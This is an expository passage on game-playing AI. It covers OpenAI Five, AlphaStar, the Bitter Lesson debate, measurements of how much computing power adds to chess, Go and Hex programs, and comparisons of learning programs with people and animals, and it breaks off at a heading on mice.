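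The matches used a restricted version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules left out items that let a player control several units at once. When OpenAI tried to extend the pool to 25 heroes, the program reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new ones but did not reach professional level in time. Handwritten scripts decided which items to buy. At every step, the program also received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, information that a human has to gather by looking around the map and clicking on things. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 or so typical of people.

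These limits make the victory narrower, but they don't account for how the program played. Berner and colleagues continued training it with different time horizons, meaning how far into the future rewards counted, and its play kept improving up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. The program did no explicit planning and never examined a future position, yet it learned to act for benefits many minutes away, which is much of what planning is for.

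DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a game in which many strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only its current self may go around that circle forever, so DeepMind trained a league of agents. The main agents were trained to beat all the others, and "exploiters" were trained to find weaknesses in them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which plain self-play produced nearly as high a rating as training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But the self-play program's worst win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture.

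AlphaStar also learned from people, training on 971,000 recordings of human games before any self-play. This alone placed it above 84 percent of ranked players, and it was still penalized afterward for straying too far from human play. When Vinyals and colleagues left out the human data in a smaller experiment, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. Random play almost never produces the thousands of coordinated actions that a working strategy needs.

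AlphaStar won its first two matches, announced in January 2019, 5–0 against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program played only one of the game's three races, on one map. It received data on all visible units at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and reacted with a delay of 350 milliseconds, but its bursts were sometimes faster than theirs. A report on a StarCraft community site, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, compared some of its maneuvers to those of inhumanly fast bots. MaNa then won a final game against a new version that had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days.

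DeepMind answered much of this criticism later that year. The final AlphaStar played all three races through a camera-like view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. In anonymous online games, it reached the top league with every race and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games did not test it against an opponent who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. Training used twelve agents with 32 TPUs each for 44 days. The Register (2019) priced this at about $3.2 million at Google's public rates.

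### The amount of practice

The table compares the programs' practice with that of a person who plays ten board games a day for fifty years and a person who plays video games eight hours a day for twenty years.

| Program | Play during training | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | about 1.5 million games | 8 lifetimes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 27 lifetimes |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 240 lifetimes |
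| AlphaStar, January 2019 | up to 200 years per agent | 30 careers |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 6,700 careers |

Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2018. He assumed that becoming a Dota professional takes at least 12,000 hours, according to BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands*, and said that the bots gained a hundred human lifetimes of experience every day. Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, estimated that 200 years of StarCraft amounted to about ten million games.

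By this measure the programs' sample efficiency was very poor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person who takes up Dota has already spent years looking at things, handling objects and playing other games, and a Go student has books and teachers. But even if OpenAI Five's practice were divided by a thousand to allow for this, it would still amount to several careers' worth. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience can be impractical to gather outside a game or simulation, and named reducing the amount as a next challenge.

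### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat the champions, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* drew a general conclusion from seventy years of AI research. It argues that researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were fixed, although its cost has fallen exponentially for decades. They therefore tend to improve a program by adding human knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying to the researcher. In the longer run progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who found a way to use much more computation instead.

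Sutton gives four historical cases, beginning with Deep Blue's victory at chess. Go researchers spent years trying to use human knowledge to avoid search, and programs succeeded about two decades later than in chess, with large-scale search and self-play. In an American government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Networks that learn their own features later replaced them.

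Sutton concludes from these cases that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He advises researchers to stop building in what people know about space, objects or symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex, and to build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things.

The move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero fits Sutton's lesson very well, as does OpenAI's surprise at how far scale took it. Other cases fit less well. Deep Blue relied on human chess knowledge as well as search, TD-Gammon needed hand-crafted features to reach the top, and AlphaStar needed human games to play at all well. Sutton could answer that TD-Gammon and AlphaStar only show the limits of the computing power available at the time, since AlphaGo also needed human games and AlphaGo Zero later did without them. But he could say the same about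 almost any counterexample, which makes the lesson hard to refute.

Later research has given the bitter lesson some support. According to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, a review of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of results, because it shows only what researchers chose to do. The article also cites a reinforcement-learning comparison in which general techniques for stabilizing a network's training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

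### How much was built into AlphaZero

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had objected to this way of reading the results more than a year before Sutton's essay. DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018) replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that any learner's abilities depend on its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing information, its built-in knowledge, and its experience. The abilities of a true blank slate would depend almost entirely on experience.

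AlphaGo Zero had much more built-in structure. Its programmers gave it the rules, the layout of the board and Monte Carlo tree search. It used convolution, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point of the board, so it could recognize in one corner a shape it had learned in another. It also exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. Marcus points out that DQN had no rules and no tree search and was in this respect closer to a blank slate. He suspected that DQN would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. His inference is plausible, but he had no experiment to show it.

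Marcus also thought the built-in parts tied AlphaZero to one game. A person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, try to lose on purpose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaZero could do none of these without new training or programming. People start with less knowledge specific to Go than was built into AlphaZero, but with more knowledge that is useful elsewhere.

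DeepMind's own work answers part of the objection. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, although AlphaZero had trained on about four times as many games. Silver and colleagues also openly list what they built in, chiefly the rules and a network whose structure matches the board. Marcus had expected a single system for board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than the separate systems had. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, makes that look doubtful. It played Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and it learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to simulate them. However, DeepMind still had to supply the tree search, as Marcus had argued.

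The dispute went beyond games. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, cause and effect, and paths through space. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus pointed out that LeCun's most famous contribution, convolution, is built-in knowledge about images, and that LeCun had once written that good performance on real problems requires some built-in knowledge. Others told Marcus that evolution is itself a form of learning. He thought this made the word so broad that it covered both sides of the argument, and remarked that one might as well say rock formations have learned. Even if evolution counts as learning, an engineer who wants a robot to walk still has to decide what to build into it.

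### Human work and total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that researchers had moved human ingenuity to other parts of AI rather than removing it. People design the network and the training procedure, and they collect and label the data. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

Brooks's main example is also convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. A network could in principle learn this, but it would take vastly more training. He also describes a network that classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. He argues that people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can tell an object's color under different lighting.

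*The Bitter Lesson* concedes part of this, saying that modern vision systems still use convolution and certain invariances. Sutton claims only that they contain less human knowledge than earlier systems. A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, because learned features had beaten hand-designed ones in vision, but researchers still needed better ways to build in constraints that rule out wrong answers and keep the right ones.

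Training runs also provide evidence for Brooks. After OpenAI finished developing its Dota program, it trained a second one from scratch with the final design. The new program needed about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98 percent of its games against the first. Berner and colleagues attribute this efficiency to lessons from the first run, so what people learned in ten months of engineering saved a great deal of computation.

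Brooks also objected that chips were no longer improving as fast and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Another commenter replied that people need some 10,000 hours to master a skill and a machine may train in hours or days, so the total energy could be similar. At those figures, a brain would use 200 kilowatt-hours in 10,000 hours, enough to run the car's computers for 80 hours. The answer on Brooks's page was that 10,000 hours is what it takes to become an expert, while children learn many concepts in seconds that a network needs millions of examples to learn. Poor sample efficiency is also the game programs' greatest weakness.

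### What "ultimately" tells a researcher

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen accepted much of Sutton's history but found the conclusion hard to use. *The Bitter Lesson* says that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective". Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means in five years, twenty or a hundred. He guesses that if someone had tried AlphaZero's approach in 1997, Deep Blue would have beaten it easily, though he admits he has no evidence. If he is right, a researcher who wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997 was right to build in chess knowledge, even if general methods were more effective by 2017.

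Sutton's essay states that massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. This rough time scale is more useful than "ultimately", but it doesn't fit chess very well, where twenty years separated Deep Blue from AlphaZero. It also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Brooks doubted that it would, whereas Nielsen expected perhaps another factor of a million over the next few decades, from specialized chips and three-dimensional designs.

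Nielsen also questions the choice of cases. Nobody had used deep learning to make an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms based on human understanding had contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster computers had. He thinks that leaving such problems out because they aren't AI would define AI as whatever handwritten methods do badly. Language models now write much ordinary software, which weakens his point about operating systems and calculators, although the programs they write still work by explicit rules.

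Nielsen quotes a better boundary from Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, who thought that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Rezende had seen rapid progress in particle physics and protein folding from networks with known symmetries built in. The economist Brad DeLong also considered where the lesson applies, six years after Sutton's essay. He wrote in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) that a great deal depends on knowing which problems are enough like the ones that search and learning have solved.

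Berner and colleagues expected their game-playing methods to work in any contest between two sides that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Many games meet this condition, but a rat can't learn this way because it has only one life to practice in.

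## How much of playing strength computing power explains

The dispute over the bitter lesson was about whether computation or human ideas deserve more credit for progress. Board games allow a numerical answer because the Elo scale measures gains from either source in the same units, and researchers can change a program's computing power without changing anything else.

### Belle and one more half-move

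Ken Thompson ran the first well-known experiment of this kind around 1980 with his chess machine Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He had Belle play itself, with one side searching a half-move deeper than the other. The sides were otherwise identical, so any difference in their scores had to come from the extra search or luck. His first results, from 1982, covered depths of 3 to 8 half-moves and showed an average gain of 246 Elo points per extra half-move. A second series with J. H. Condon, at depths of 4 to 9, showed a gain of 217. An extra half-move multiplies the work by about six when pruning is close to ideal, so these gains equal roughly 280 to 320 points for a tenfold increase in compute.

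Belle's gains from each extra half-move of search stayed almost constant, although people had expected them to shrink. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, showed that the evidence for this was weak because each match had lasted only 20 games. If the deeper-searching side scores 15 out of 20, the 95 percent confidence range for its advantage runs from about 40 to 480 rating points. Other researchers repeated the test with four more programs and found gains of 195 to 232 rating points per half-move, but they played at most 80 games per match. Heinz estimated that it takes at least 1,000 games per match to tell whether the gains are shrinking.

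He then had Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, play 14,650 games against itself. The table shows four of the seven matches.

| Search depths in half-moves | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
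| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The deeper side lost about one game in ten at every depth, but its gains shrank as draws gradually replaced its wins. This is likely because a program already searching 11 half-moves ahead makes few mistakes that one more half-move would expose. Heinz had enough games to show that the gains were falling but not exactly how fast, and he tested only one program at these depths.

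### Sixty years of chess programs

Thompson and colleagues, led by Neil Thompson of MIT (not Belle's Ken Thompson), compared different programs across history. They collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Up to 2006 the ratings came from games against people, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship. The line that best fits 31 programs is

rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions examined per second)

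The predicted rating is about 1,800 for a program that examines a thousand positions a second and 2,530 for one that examines a million. It rises by 242 points with each tenfold increase in speed.

Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in strength. This means that predicting each program's rating from the line, instead of guessing the average rating for every program, reduces the sum of the squared errors by 88 percent.

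The yearly figures seem consistent with this. Speed grew by about 38 percent a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. At 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, that growth would add 34 points a year. The programs gained 37.6, so compute appears to account for nine-tenths of the progress.

This calculation can't separate the effect of speed from that of algorithms, which were improving over the same years. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed was worth only 120 points, and better algorithms added 17 points a year. Speed would then have contributed 0.14 × 120, or about 17 points a year, for a total of 34. If both had grown steadily, a regression on speed alone would attribute all 34 points to speed. It would estimate about 240 points per tenfold increase, twice the true effect, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

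Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of computing power. It depends partly on the programmer, since more efficient code examines more positions on the same chip. It also doesn't count how much computation a program does on each position, so AlphaZero would look slow because it does a lot.

A standard remedy is to compare changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels. Two trends that merely rise together should then show no relationship. When Thompson and colleagues did this for Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was still worth 209 points. In chess the figure fell to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it could easily be due to chance, and speed explained only 3 percent of the variation. The test may understate the effect of computing power, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. The chess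 test was also so noisy that it proves little either way, with a typical error of about 1,770 points, nearly as large as the whole improvement since 1957.

Thompson and colleagues base their claim that more computing power causes stronger play mainly on engineering practice. Engineers often test what more computation would do before they pay for it. Deep Blue's team, for instance, planned its hardware on an estimate that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. Owners also spent heavily on larger machines, which would be strange if the machines didn't help. This argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers running top programs began to fall.

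For Go, the study used 104 programs from 1990 onward and found almost the same slope, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. But computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation in ratings. Go programs with similar computing power differed much more in strength, with ratings about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess. This is probably partly because Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much better without a new generation of chips. Extra computing power can therefore add about as much strength in Go as in chess, even though it explains nearly twice as much of the variation in chess.

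### Swapping old and new

A more direct way to separate software from hardware is to run a new program at the speed of an old computer, or an old program at the speed of a new one. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine and measured how its rating fell, using more than 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older programs. Its rating dropped to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at about 68 million instructions a second, slightly below the 70 million that a 486 processor from 1994 could execute. With modern software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

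For this test, Hippke used old benchmark results to convert between computers instead of running the program on a real 486. The conversion has an estimated error of 20 to 50 percent, and Hippke did not reduce the memory to what a 1994 machine would have had. These errors are small compared with the saving in compute, which Hippke estimates at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The same results give a rough estimate of how much computing power adds when the software is fixed. Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3,400 to 2,850 as its computing power dropped from 100,000 million instructions a second to 68 million. That is a loss of 550 points over 3.2 powers of ten, or about 170 points per power of ten. At this rate, growth in computing power of 0.14 powers of ten a year would account for 24 of the 37.6 points that chess programs gained annually, a little under two-thirds instead of nine-tenths. But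 at the rate Belle showed in self-play, the same growth would account for 39 to 44 points a year, more than the programs gained. The effect of computing power evidently depends on the program and how strong it already is, so no single share can hold for the whole history.

A follow-up by Hippke, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), ran the test in the other direction. The first attempt used Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but modern Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match showed a large gap without measuring its size. Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer had become about eight times faster between those years, and giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on a list that tests many programs, and 631 points apart when Stockfish's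 developers tested them only against each other. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better algorithms the rest.

Another of the post's results gives a similar answer without using ratings. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, so the software improvements were worth five doublings of compute. Hardware had supplied three doublings over the same period. If each doubling counts equally, hardware contributed three of the eight, or 38 percent. Both estimates come from fast games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but hadn't tested them.

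Algorithms have also improved quickly outside chess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did a similar swap in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and modern programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

### Hex, where the game can grow

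Stockfish uses its compute to search during a game, while programs that learn use most of theirs for training. Jones measured how much both kinds of compute add to playing strength in Hex. Hex is useful for this because a larger board is an easy way to make the game harder. On boards up to nine by nine, Jones could also compare the trained networks with a program that plays perfectly.

Jones saved about 2,800 snapshots of the roughly 200 networks at different stages of training and had them play one another. The ratings of the best networks at each level of compute followed a similar curve for every board size. At first, the networks played at random and extra training made no difference. Then their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until the networks reached perfect play.

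With compute held fixed, each step up in board size (from seven by seven to eight by eight, for instance) lowered the rating by 430 points relative to perfect play. The fitted slope, before rounding, was 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, so each step multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Six steps, from three by three to nine by nine, multiply it by about 118,000. If the pattern continued, an 11-by-11 board would need about 49 times as much compute as a nine-by-nine board.

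The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on large boards from networks trained on small ones, and his error shrank quickly as he included more board sizes. This is strong evidence that compute determines the level of play when the learning method stays the same. Every network used AlphaZero's method, so the results don't show how much compute a better method would have saved.

Jones also measured how far training can substitute for search during play. On the nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training made up for about fifteen times less search. A network that needed to examine 150 positions per move could thus play equally well with 10 after ten times the training. Jones had expected training to take much more computation than search for the same gain in strength, and suggests that one substitutes for the other so easily because a search only has to find a good move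 in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

### What twice the compute is worth

A constant number of points per tenfold increase leads to a simple formula for the result of a game, which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, derive from the definition of the Elo rating:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (opponent's compute / own compute)^α)

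The exponent α is the number of rating points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. For the historical chess programs it is 242/400, or about 0.6. A program with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.5^0.6), or 0.60. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two programs' compute, so going from one computer to two helps as much as going from a thousand to two thousand.

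Neumann and Gros trained networks with AlphaZero's method on two small games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The exponent was 0.55 for both games, although a player has at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

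| Programs compared | Extra compute used for | Points per tenfold increase | Expected score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | playing | 242 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Go programs since 1990 | playing | 246 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Stockfish 8 at different speeds | playing | about 170 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Hex networks | training | about 500 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
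| Connect Four and Pentago networks | training | 220 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Doubling the compute gives a modest advantage in every row. Programs became superhuman because their makers doubled it many times, which was affordable while chips kept getting cheaper.

It isn't clear why added compute improves play so much more in Hex than in the other two small games. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be a difference between the games or between the networks. They varied only the width of their networks, while Jones also varied the number of layers.

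Their results also show that the strength gained from compute depends on how it is used. Larger networks learned more from the same number of positions. The best way to use a fixed amount of compute was to train a large network and stop well before it had finished improving. If the same rule holds for Go and chess, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. DeepMind may still have had good reason to keep them small, because a smaller network runs faster during a game.

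But larger networks aren't always stronger. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers (draughts) and on Oware, an African game in which players move seeds between pits. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point, but the largest networks were weaker. Oware networks trained with different settings were stronger, which shows that these networks hadn't reached perfect play.

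The paper attributes the decline to how often different positions come up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most frequent positions are mostly early ones, where a good move matters a great deal. Games of checkers and Oware tend to end in a small set of similar positions, so some unimportant late positions also come up very often. The larger networks used their extra capacity on these late positions, becoming more accurate on them and less accurate on the important early ones.

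### AlphaGo Zero without its search

We can see from AlphaGo Zero how much of a learned program's strength comes from searching while it plays. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) tested a larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They also tested its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability.

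| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points, even though each program had only five seconds per move. By the Elo formula, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. This strongly supports the view that superhuman Go depended on search.

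The network was still very good without search. It rated only 89 points below the version that had beaten Fan Hui 5–0, which gave it an expected score of 0.37 against that version. It examined no future positions, while the older program searched on 176 graphics processors. Later chess networks have also reached a high level without search.

Even when the network plays without search, it benefits from the enormous amount of search used to train it. Similarly, Jones's well-trained Hex networks needed less search during a game. The rating of 3,055 shows how well a network can play without looking ahead, but not how well it could have learned to play without search during training.

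The researchers also measured the value of better network design by training four networks on the same games and giving them the same search and time per move. Switching from the older type of network to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, gained over 600 points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, gained about another 600. At the historical rate for Go programs, a 600-point gain would otherwise take about 275 times as much computing power. Part of the single network's gain came from its running faster, so the comparison doesn't fully separate design from computing power.

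### What "explains" can mean

Thompson and colleagues write that compute explains 88 percent of the variation in chess among the 31 programs they studied. That share depends on how widely the programs differ in compute and in everything else. If all 31 had run at the same speed, compute would have explained none of the variation, although doubling it would have helped each program just as much. The paper's conclusion allows for this by crediting computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

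There is much better evidence that more compute makes programs stronger. Belle, Fritz and Stockfish all played better when they could search more and nothing else changed. But Stockfish's later versions and AlphaGo Zero's network design show that better ideas also make programs stronger when compute stays the same. The two contributions often don't simply add up, and then there is no meaningful way to give each a percentage of the credit. Hippke found that modern software had less of an advantage on very slow computers, where no program can do much. In Go, MoGo's developers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which makes good use of many processors, and then moved the program to supercomputers in 2008. The algorithm and the extra hardware each made the other more useful.

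A stronger version of the compute claim is that computing power can substitute for insight. The swaps support this within limits. About 32 times the compute could replace eight years of work on Stockfish, at least in fast games. But the compute needed grows exponentially with the gain in strength. At 242 points per tenfold increase, gaining 500 points in chess takes about 116 times the compute, and gaining 1,000 takes more than 13,000 times. Substitution also requires a method that can use the extra compute, which the largest Oware networks lacked.

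These measurements cannot show whether a player reasons. Jones describes a toy contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. This is close to the result for Hex, although the players in the toy contest have no skill. Jones suggests that a Hex network might have a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute, but treats the match as a coincidence until it appears in other games. It did not appear in Connect Four or Pentago, where doubling the compute gives an expected score of 0.59 rather than 0.67.

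Even an exact match would not have ruled out reasoning. A player who thought carefully about every idea, and had time to consider twice as many as its opponent, could produce the same curve. The curve could also hide many small insights. The 2024 paper by Neumann and Gros tests a theory, first proposed for language models, that a network learns each small piece of a task all at once, starting with the most common. In Connect Four, they found the lowest errors on the most common positions, as the theory predicted, but accuracy fell gradually rather than sharply from common positions to rare ones.

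A rating summarizes results over many games but doesn't show how the player found its moves. To distinguish a player that reasons from one that has learned a huge number of patterns, researchers need positions where the familiar pattern suggests one move and correct calculation leads to another.

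## Testing learned agents against animals and children, 2016 to 2023

Elo ratings measure a program's skill at a game it has already practiced, not how quickly it would learn a different game or how much of its knowledge would carry over. From 2016 onward, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers examined these questions more directly by studying how programs, people and animals handle unfamiliar tasks.

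### What people and animals bring to a new task

Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, and three colleagues used the Atari game *Frostbite* to show what they thought learning programs lacked. The player jumps between drifting ice floes to build an igloo and must enter it before the temperature drops too far. The learning program DQN practiced for far longer than the human tester but scored less than a tenth as much.

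In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake and colleagues argue that people learn quickly because they build models that explain what they see. Even infants have what psychologists call intuitive physics: they expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. People also learn what causes what, and can use these causal models for new purposes. Someone who has learned to play *Frostbite* can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points. DQN would need new training for each goal, because its network only estimates the usual reward.

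Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, thought that much of what animals do is innate rather than learned. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he points out that a foal can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. He attributes such abilities to brain wiring that evolution has shaped and the genome passes on.

The human genome is far too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, so specifying one takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Listing 1,000 connections for every neuron would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome must encode compact rules for wiring a brain, and suggests that this bottleneck favors rules that work in many situations.

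Murray Shanahan of DeepMind and Imperial College London and his colleagues proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020) that researchers test programs on what animals understand without language, such as the fact that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such knowledge would make a learner more general. They imagine a five-year-old who has formed the idea of a journey from being driven to nursery and walking to the shops. When she has to fetch a magic ring from a distant castle in a computer game, she looks for a means of transport and considers riding the unicorn.

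These arguments share the view of Moravec and Brooks that perception and physical action are a large part of intelligence. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues drew the conclusion about animals most plainly. They cite how bees communicate, migratory birds navigate and crows use tools, and write that even the most ingenious artificial systems fall "dramatically short" of the general intelligence of many animals. They think that if animal minds work mostly by association, larger networks with more compute might be enough for machines to catch up without a new method.

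### Chollet's measure of intelligence

A fair comparison has to take account of how much each learner already knew and how much it practiced. François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a way to do this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks. Without its weights for different tasks and training histories, his formula is

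intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalization difficulty is the share of a complete solution that is missing from the best solution to the training situations alone. It is zero if training covers everything that can come up. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system had at the start, whether from programmers or from evolution. Experience is the relevant information the system receives that it did not already have, so repeating a lesson adds to experience only if the system has not yet learned it.

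Suppose two players both reach a skill of 1. The first started with 0.3 of the solution, received another 0.1 as experience, and faced a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Its score is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The second started with 0.1, received 0.9 as experience, and trained so broadly that the difficulty was only 0.1. Its score is 0.1/1.0, or 0.1, less than a tenth of the first player's.

Unlimited practice lowers the score because it adds to the experience in the denominator and makes the test situations more like those in training. Chollet argues that developers with enough data, or enough time to write rules by hand, can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. A high score on such a task is then better evidence of the developers' resources than of what the system would do elsewhere. He also published a set of visual puzzles, ARC, whose later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists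 of unfamiliar games.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly for a mouse or for AlphaZero, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. Even so, the foal would still get little credit for walking, because evolution supplied most of the solution. To the extent that Zador is right about innate wiring, an animal's quick start is weaker evidence of efficient learning.

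### People and programs at Atari games

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded how people improved at *Frostbite* and several other Atari games. People learned to play well in minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. People did better early on if they had first read the instructions or watched someone else play.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much of this speed came from people's prior knowledge. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), they built a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, and changed its appearance without changing its rules. Some versions replaced the familiar objects with plain colored blocks. In others, the ladders no longer looked climbable, or objects blended into the background. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty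 minutes when the researchers removed several kinds of cue together. Most of the changes made little difference to a reinforcement-learning program, which had no prior knowledge of ladders or keys.

This experiment supports Lake and colleagues' account of why people learn quickly. It also makes the usual comparison look less fair to machines, since a game designed for people is full of hints that only people can use. Even so, people's twenty minutes is far less than the machines' hundreds of hours.

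Programs later closed much of this gap. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 games from about two hours of play. On a scale where random play counts as zero, its median score was slightly above the human tester's, and its mean was nearly twice the tester's. EfficientZero used MuZero's combination of search and a learned model. It also trained the model to predict what the next screen would be like, so it could learn from moves that earned no reward. It still did far worse than the tester at *Frostbite*.

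*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) reported human-level results from the same two hours without search. Its program used a larger network and trained on each piece of experience many times. More computation can therefore replace some experience, and DQN's low sample efficiency was not inherent to reinforcement learning. Like DQN, however, both programs trained a new network from scratch for every game, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

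Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021. Their program, EMPA, started with general concepts of objects, agents and collisions, which it used to learn each game's rules and plan ahead. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, which shows that the kind of knowledge Lake and colleagues described can enable a program to learn at human speed. However, its programmers had supplied much of that knowledge, and EMPA received a description of the objects on the screen instead of having to find them in an image.

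### Mice in a labyrinth

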